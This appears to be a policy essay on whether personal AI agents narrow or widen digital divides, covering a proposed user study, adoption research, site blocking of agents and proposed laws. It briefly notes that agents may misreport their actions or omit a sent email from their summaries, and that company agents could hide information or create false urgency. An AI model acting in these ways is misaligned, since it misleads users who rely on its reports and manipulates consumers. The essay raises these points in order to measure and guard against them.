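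*EComAgentBench* (2026), another shopping benchmark, also found that agents struggle with unstated needs. The average accuracy of seven models fell from 51.8% on requests with at most one unstated requirement to 27.2% on those with three or more. Adding stated requirements didn't have this effect.

### A test that a small team could run

A small team could replace the simulated shopper with real laypeople and keep the written list of wishes. The following procedure is based on parts of several of these studies, though nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

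1. **Recruit two groups.** One could contain 100 people who have never used an agent and the other 100 who use one every week. Some people will drop out. In Bean and colleagues' trial, about 7% of those who started the main task didn't finish, so the team should recruit about 110 per group. It should also ask how much people know about the subject of the errand.

2. **Record intentions in private.** Before they see the agent, participants choose an errand of their own, such as disputing a bill. They tell an interviewer what they want, what would upset them and what the agent must not do, and divide ten points among their wishes. The team keeps this record from the agent.

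3. **Let people instruct the agent in their own words.** Nobody helps them. The agent works with copies of their documents and a test email account, and a member of the team plays the company on the other side. The software logs every action, because agents sometimes misreport what they did.

4. **Ask what they think of the result.** Participants see what an ordinary user would see and rate their satisfaction. They say whether anything went wrong, then go through a list of possible problems, since people recognize more failures than they recall.

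5. **Compare the log with the record.** Two people who don't know which group a participant belongs to mark each wish as respected, broken or not applicable. They also list any action that the record doesn't cover, and the team asks the participant about it.

6. **Test whether people can spot errors.** Everyone reviews two finished errands, one of which contains a planted mistake, such as an email that the agent sent but left out of its summary. The errand without a mistake shows how often people raise false alarms.

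The interview in step 2 may improve people's instructions by getting them to think about what they want. To measure this, the team could interview a random half of each group after they have instructed the agent but before they see what it did. Some people will change their minds once they see the result. The team should let them say so, but keep the original record and report both scores.

The planted mistake matters because agents may not make enough mistakes of their own. If the agent went against a person's wish in 30% of runs, only 30 people in each group would have a real error to find, and the margin of error for the share who found it would be about 18 percentage points.

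For a percentage *p* measured in *n* people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The margin of error is largest when *p* is 50%. With 100 people, that margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or about 10 percentage points. For a difference between two groups of 100, it is about 14 points, and the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 20 points. Dividing the same 200 people into four groups by AI experience and knowledge of the subject would raise the margin for each group to about 14 points, so a small team should choose one main comparison in advance.

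The Microsoft and Georgia Tech researchers paid people $25 for a survey that typically took 42 minutes. Paying 220 participants the same amount would cost $5,500. However, these sessions would probably take longer, and the team would also have to pay for the interviews and scoring.

The team should report each measure separately for each group. These results are invented:

| Measure | New to agents | Weekly users | Gap, with 95% margin |
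|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished the task | 80% | 82% | 2 ± 11 points |
| User was satisfied | 78% | 75% | 3 ± 12 points |
| Agent broke none of the user's firm limits | 55% | 72% | 17 ± 13 points |
| User spotted the planted mistake | 30% | 55% | 25 ± 13 points |

With these results, a team that measured only completion and satisfaction would find no clear difference between the groups. It would miss that agents broke newcomers' limits more often and that newcomers were less likely to notice a mistake.

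## Whether agents narrow or widen digital divides

If newcomers get worse results from agents and are less likely to notice, as in that invented table, agents could give the least help to the people who need it most. Researchers have studied this kind of inequality, which they call a digital divide, since the late 1990s, when computers and the internet reached some people long before others. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) describes three levels of the divide.

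| Level | What differs between people | How it might affect the invented tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether they have the technology | No affordable agent works well in the tenant's language |
| Skill and use | How well they use it, and for what | The tenant forgets to mention the reference |
| Benefit | What they gain or lose from it | The tenant gets $900, while a neighbour with a better agent gets $1,200 |

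Closing the gap in access to a technology can still leave a gap in how people use it. In studies of the early internet, educated users were more likely to read news, send email and look things up, while less educated users spent more time on social media.

### Three ways agents can be unequal

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework covering the availability, quality and quantity of the agents people have to work with.

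People can use an agent only if a company offers it where they live, the law permits it and their equipment can run it. They must also be able to afford it, and it must work in a language they know. An agent also needs software that connects it to email, shops and other services, so access to a chatbot isn't enough.

An agent's quality includes the model's intelligence, speed and reliability, the tools it can use, and its disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tools to matter most for inequality, since an agent without tools can only give advice.

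The number of agents a user can run matters because several can work on a task at once. A letting company could run one agent for each of 500 departing tenants and others to search old photographs for damage, while a tenant on a free plan might have only one. Extra agents add less when they are alike, because they tend to produce the same work.

Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because people can delegate to many of them at once and agents compete with each other directly. For example, a tenant could lose money if the landlord has a better negotiating agent, whereas a landlord's faster computer did the tenant no harm. People with few alternatives are also likely to depend on their agents more, so a bad agent or an outage would hurt them more.

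### Who uses AI, and for what

Early users of agents were mostly people who already had advantages. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), by researchers at Perplexity and Harvard, draws on hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. People in richer and better educated countries were more likely to use its agent, as were people in fields such as technology, academia and finance. Personal tasks made up 55% of requests. But the study covers one product in its first months, and other products may attract different people.

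Chatbot use also varies by age and education. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, 58% of US adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 or over. The figures have surely risen since, though the gap may not have closed.

Whether the gap between countries is widening or narrowing depends on how one measures it. Daepp and Slaughter cite a Microsoft report that adoption grew twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South in the second half of 2025. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that ChatGPT use has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries. Both can be true because a country where use rises from 2% to 4% of people has doubled its use, while one where it rises from 20% to 24% has added twice as many percentage points.

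To find out what people do once they have access, Daepp and Slaughter sampled 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. The 54,841 users lived in 227 countries and territories, and each had used the chatbot at least five times.

Schoolwork was a more common use in poorer countries (its rank correlation with income per person was −0.64), and leisure was more common in richer ones (0.69). This reverses the pattern from the early internet and could mean people in poorer countries are using AI to catch up. But students may be the first people to adopt chatbots there, or people in richer countries may have moved their work to paid products the study didn't cover.

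The study's household tasks category, which includes personal finance and finding housing, is the closest to a personal agent's errands. Household tasks and personal care together were the main use for fewer than 10% of users, and both were more common in richer countries. So in 2024, even people with a free chatbot seldom used it mainly for problems like the tenant's.

Language also affected use. Daepp and Slaughter compared how often people wrote in each language with how well 15 models did on an exam in that language. The models averaged 64.6% in languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% in those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% in African languages. People seldom wrote in a language other than English unless models scored at least about 65% in it, and they almost never wrote in African languages.

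Newer models handle more languages well, so this gap has probably narrowed. The study can't show that poor performance caused the low use. But it suggests that many people were describing their problems in a second language, which may make it harder to explain an instruction like "don't sour things with her".

### The case that agents narrow divides

People who expect agents to reduce inequality point first to the interface. A form requires users to know which box their problem belongs in, but they can describe the problem to an agent in their own words, aloud if necessary. This could greatly help people who read poorly. In the OECD's 2023 survey of adult skills, 28% of US adults scored at or below Level 1 in literacy, meaning they can understand short, simple texts at most.

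An agent could also help people who can't use a website because of a disability, for example by filling in a badly designed form for a blind user. WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, found in 2025 that 94.8% of the million most popular home pages had detectable accessibility faults, such as missing labels that a screen reader needs. But many agents rely on the same labels, so a page that doesn't work with a screen reader may not work with an agent either.

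Jugalbandi, a chatbot launched in India in 2023, shows how this might work in public services. People ask about government programmes by text or voice on WhatsApp, and it replies in their own language with information from official documents, which are often in English. Jugalbandi only gives information, but an agent could also fill in the application. Sharp and colleagues expect such agents to find benefits that people haven't claimed, which would help poorer people most because paperwork burdens them most.

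The second part of the case is about representation. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could give ordinary people the kinds of help that mainly wealthy people get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans got no or inadequate legal help for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

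Many of these problems are too small to justify hiring a lawyer. At $300 an hour, four hours of a lawyer's time would cost as much as the tenant's $1,200 deposit. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make many such tasks worth attempting for the first time.

Agents might also make up for a user's lack of experience. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that organizations often do well in court because they go there repeatedly. A landlord with 200 flats learns which deposit claims succeed, but most tenants have few disputes to learn from. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could draw on millions of past transactions, giving each user the bargaining power of someone who makes such deals all the time.

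On this view, agents should be compared with the help people have now, which is often none. A flawed agent could be better than that and still be much worse than a good lawyer. But it might also be no better than what people already have. In Bean's medical trial, people who used a chatbot did no better than people who used their usual sources, and a tenant with no agent would at least have kept the reference.

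### The case that agents widen divides

Better agents usually cost more because companies charge more for stronger models and complex tasks use more computing power. Sharp and colleagues therefore expect most people to have access to basic agents, but inequality to continue in the most valuable uses.

Even people who use the same agent can get different results. In *Agentic Interactions*, outcomes depended heavily on who had written the instructions. A field experiment in Kenya suggests that knowledge of the subject also matters. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI mentor based on GPT-4 and found no average effect on business results. In working-paper versions of the study, owners whose businesses were already doing well gained 15% to 20%, while struggling owners did 8% to 10% worse than similar owners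 without the mentor. The struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems.

That mentor ran on an old model and only gave advice. Still, the people who started behind fell further behind, which suggests that giving everyone the same tool can widen the gap.

People who lose out may not notice, as in Project Deal. A tenant who settled for $900 wouldn't know that a better agent could have got $1,100.

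Companies can also use agents against consumers. Sharp and colleagues worry that a company's agents could hide information or create false urgency faster and on a larger scale than any sales team.

Once most people have agents, those without them may be worse off than before. Shahidi and colleagues note that AI has made it so easy to apply for jobs that many firms report several times as many applications as in earlier years. Someone who writes one careful application by hand now competes with all those applications. Similarly, landlords who receive a polished letter from every departing tenant may start to ignore letters. Sharp and colleagues raise the same concern about public services that governments design for agents to use.

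### Does a good interview make skill matter less?

The two sides disagree partly about whether skill at instructing agents will keep its value. Sharp and colleagues expect technical skill to matter less as people become able to delegate complex tasks in ordinary language.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an agent may not know what someone wants. The agent can misread what the person says, or the person may be unable to say it fully. Better models reduce the first problem but may not solve the second, which is likely to matter more for some tasks than others. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about light, noise, schools and things they haven't thought about yet.

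A good interview addresses the second problem. In the SymptomAI trial, agents that asked questions were more accurate than one that let the user lead. But an average improvement doesn't show that the gap between skilled and unskilled users got smaller. These invented figures show how often two kinds of user might get what they wanted:

| | Own instructions | Interview A | Interview B |
|---|---|---|---|
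| Experienced users | 70% | 76% | 85% |
| Newcomers | 50% | 70% | 65% |
| Gap | 20 points | 6 points | 20 points |

Both interviews help newcomers, but only interview A narrows the divide. To tell them apart, researchers could randomly assign experienced users and newcomers either to write their own instructions or to answer an agent's questions, then compare the two gaps. They would need a lot of people. With 200 in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error for the change in the gap would be up to

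1.96 × √(4 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 14 points.

A test like this should also measure how well people check the agent's work. An agent that asks the tenant about the reference can make up for poor instructions, but its questions won't help the tenant notice a letter that it left out of its summary. I suspect agents that interview users well will make skill at instructing them matter much less, and most of the remaining gap will be in noticing mistakes.

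### Is a cheap model good enough?

The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If this continues, today's best agents will soon be cheap. Sharp and colleagues think a cheaper tier may be good enough for most basic uses, even if the best models keep an advantage.

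Whether a cheap agent is good enough depends on whether it has an opponent. If it fills in a benefits form correctly, a better agent can't improve on the result. But when a tenant negotiates with a landlord, the tenant's agent can improve every year and still get worse terms if the landlord's agent improves faster.

Companies can also spread the cost of a better agent over many disputes. Suppose a letting company pays $20,000 a year for one and has 400 deposit disputes. That is $50 per dispute, which is easy to justify if the agent saves the company $100 each time. The tenant has one dispute and can't justify spending anything like $20,000. A tenants' union with 400 disputes a year could match the company, but somebody would have to organize it. (These numbers are invented too.)

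Models still differ widely, as Visa's shopping test showed. But the test compared models from different companies, so it doesn't show how the agents used by poor and rich customers differ. Sharp and colleagues propose measuring the gap between free and premium agents on the same tasks, and separately testing them against each other.

Repeating both tests every few months would do much to settle the question. I expect free agents to catch up on forms, bookings and simple purchases, but to stay behind in disputes and negotiations. Agents would then narrow some divides and widen others, so the average would be of little use.

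### Will websites let users' agents in?

A free, capable agent is of little use if websites block it, and shops differ on which agents they allow. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Amazon banned Muse, Meta's assistant, while Shopify welcomed it. Walmart allows approved agents within limits the customer sets, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). The kitchenware shop Williams Sonoma apparently allows only its own agent, Olive (KQED, *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?*, 2026).

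Some blocks are accidental. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), which retells an Engadget article, reports that Muse ran into checks on Walmart's site. The article says Walmart is a partner of Meta and hadn't designed the checks to stop Muse, according to Walmart.

Companies have good reasons to be cautious about agents. JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, called it unsafe for agents to move money by logging in as a customer and reading the screen. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. But a company that blocks other agents also protects its advertising and its own assistant. Amazon's Buy for Me feature buys from other brands' websites for its customers.

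A US appeals court has weakened one of the legal tools platforms use to block AI agents. Amazon sued Perplexity over the assistant in its Comet browser, and in March 2026 won an order that kept the assistant out of customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on August 4, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon. The court therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the federal law against computer intrusion.

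Retail Insight Network notes that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and sent the case back to the lower court. Amazon can still ban agents in its terms of service, and the ruling doesn't require shops to make their websites work with them. The agent in this case runs in a browser on the shopper's own machine. People who have only a basic phone are more likely to need an agent that runs on its provider's computers, and it's unclear whether the same reasoning would protect such an agent.

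Blocking shopping agents is probably worst for people who use them because they can't manage a shop's website. A confident shopper can place the order by hand in a few minutes, but these users have no alternative except perhaps the shop's own assistant, which may favour the shop.

Researchers could measure the problem by attempting the same tasks on a few hundred websites in three ways: by hand, with an independent agent, and with the site's own assistant. The sample should include banks, landlords' portals and benefits offices, since being shut out of these does more harm than being shut out of an online shop.

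### Public agents and fair matches

One remedy is for governments to make sure everyone has a decent agent. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", which draws on John Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things people need whatever their goals in life. On this view, justice requires that everyone can use a good enough agent, even if some people have better ones. A government could run such an agent itself or subsidize private ones.

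Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on one supplier could weaken competition, and that governments have a mixed record with digital services. In March 2024, for example, the news site The Markup found that New York City's official chatbot was wrongly telling people that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. A government-provided agent would also have a conflict of interest whenever someone wanted to challenge the government, such as over a refused benefit or a deposit on a publicly owned flat.

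Subsidies avoid that conflict, but people would have to choose an agent themselves, which is hard if they can't judge its work. A government could instead pay tenants' unions and legal aid groups to run agents for the people they already help. These groups could spread the cost over many cases, as a letting company does, and would have less reason to go easy on landlords or the state. But they would still depend on the government for money, and people they don't reach would get nothing.

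Another proposal, which Pattison and colleagues mention, is to certify how capable agents are, so that each negotiates only with others of similar strength. A landlord with a stronger agent has no reason to agree to this. Even if both sides use equal models, the side with better instructions or the ability to wait longer has an advantage. The idea makes most sense where a neutral body runs the process. An online dispute service could offer both sides the same agent and the same interview, though it couldn't stop the landlord from asking a stronger model for advice.

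### A legal right to send an agent

Pattison and colleagues, one of whom works for the AI company Imbue, argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. They compare agents to screen readers and ad blockers, which people may use even if a website's owner objects. Under their proposal, platforms would have to disclose which agents they restrict, and could restrict them only to prevent concrete harms such as fraud. Agents would have to identify themselves.

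The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) set out the proposal as a discussion draft three weeks before Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026. Platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to let users act through an agent on the same terms as in person. The agent would have to follow the user's directions and "reasonable expectations", keep records the user could see, and avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense. Users couldn't waive these protections.

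Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, compares the proposal to a 1968 decision that made US telephone companies let customers attach their own devices. But she doubts that anyone can yet verify whether an agent is loyal. If an agent chooses badly, it may be hard to tell whether it misunderstood the user or served someone else. She also questions whether the Federal Trade Commission, which would enforce the law, is still independent enough now that the president can fire its commissioners.

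Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, notes that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a room that costs far more than they expected, the loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider. Poorer users would be least able to absorb such a loss.

The bill could also make agents more expensive. It would stop providers from using people's data for advertising. This protects users, but the law firm notes that it could push providers towards subscriptions. The draft lets providers charge users a fee and includes no subsidy for people who can't pay. A right to send an agent would then mostly benefit people who already have one.

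Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a compromise between platforms and users in which only agents that meet standards for security, record-keeping and user control have protected access to platforms. They argue that developers and users have less reason to invest in agents if platforms can block any of them, but that providers may neglect risks to other people if users can send any agent they like. Their simulations favour this compromise, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the model rather than estimating them from real disputes. Small providers, such as a tenants' union, might also struggle to afford certification.

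I think a right to delegate is worth having, because without one a platform can bar its customers from using any agent except its own assistant. But it wouldn't do much for the hypothetical tenant. The tenant's email provider and bank might be large enough for the law to cover, but the landlord certainly isn't and could still refuse to deal with an agent.

### Training and human help

Training is cheaper than building a public agent, and some of what people need to know is simple. An hour might be enough to teach someone to say exactly what they want done and what the agent must not do, and to read a letter before approving it.

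Some evidence suggests that support helps. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2024), Chien and Kim gave legal aid staff access to AI tools, and those who also got support, such as office hours and examples from colleagues, reported better results. But the participants were professionals judging their own work, so the study doesn't show that a class would help a tenant.

Specific tips also go out of date as products change, and people with two jobs or poor health have the least time for a class. Relying on training can shift the blame from providers to users. Daepp and Slaughter similarly warn against expecting people to learn English when developers could improve their models. If people can use an agent safely only after a course, the provider should probably change the agent.

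Some people will still need a person to help them, because they can't describe the problem, don't trust the software or wouldn't notice a mistake. A helper can misjudge what the person wants, as relatives often do. Helpers are also scarce. The Legal Services Corporation reported in 2022 that the legal aid groups it funds turn away about half of the requests they receive.

An agent could save legal aid staff some of their scarce time by gathering documents and drafting letters before the appointment. Legal aid groups could then leave routine forms mostly to agents, with a quick check, and keep their staff for cases that involve an opponent or an irreversible step. The tenant's dispute involves both, but at $1,200 it might still be too small to get priority.
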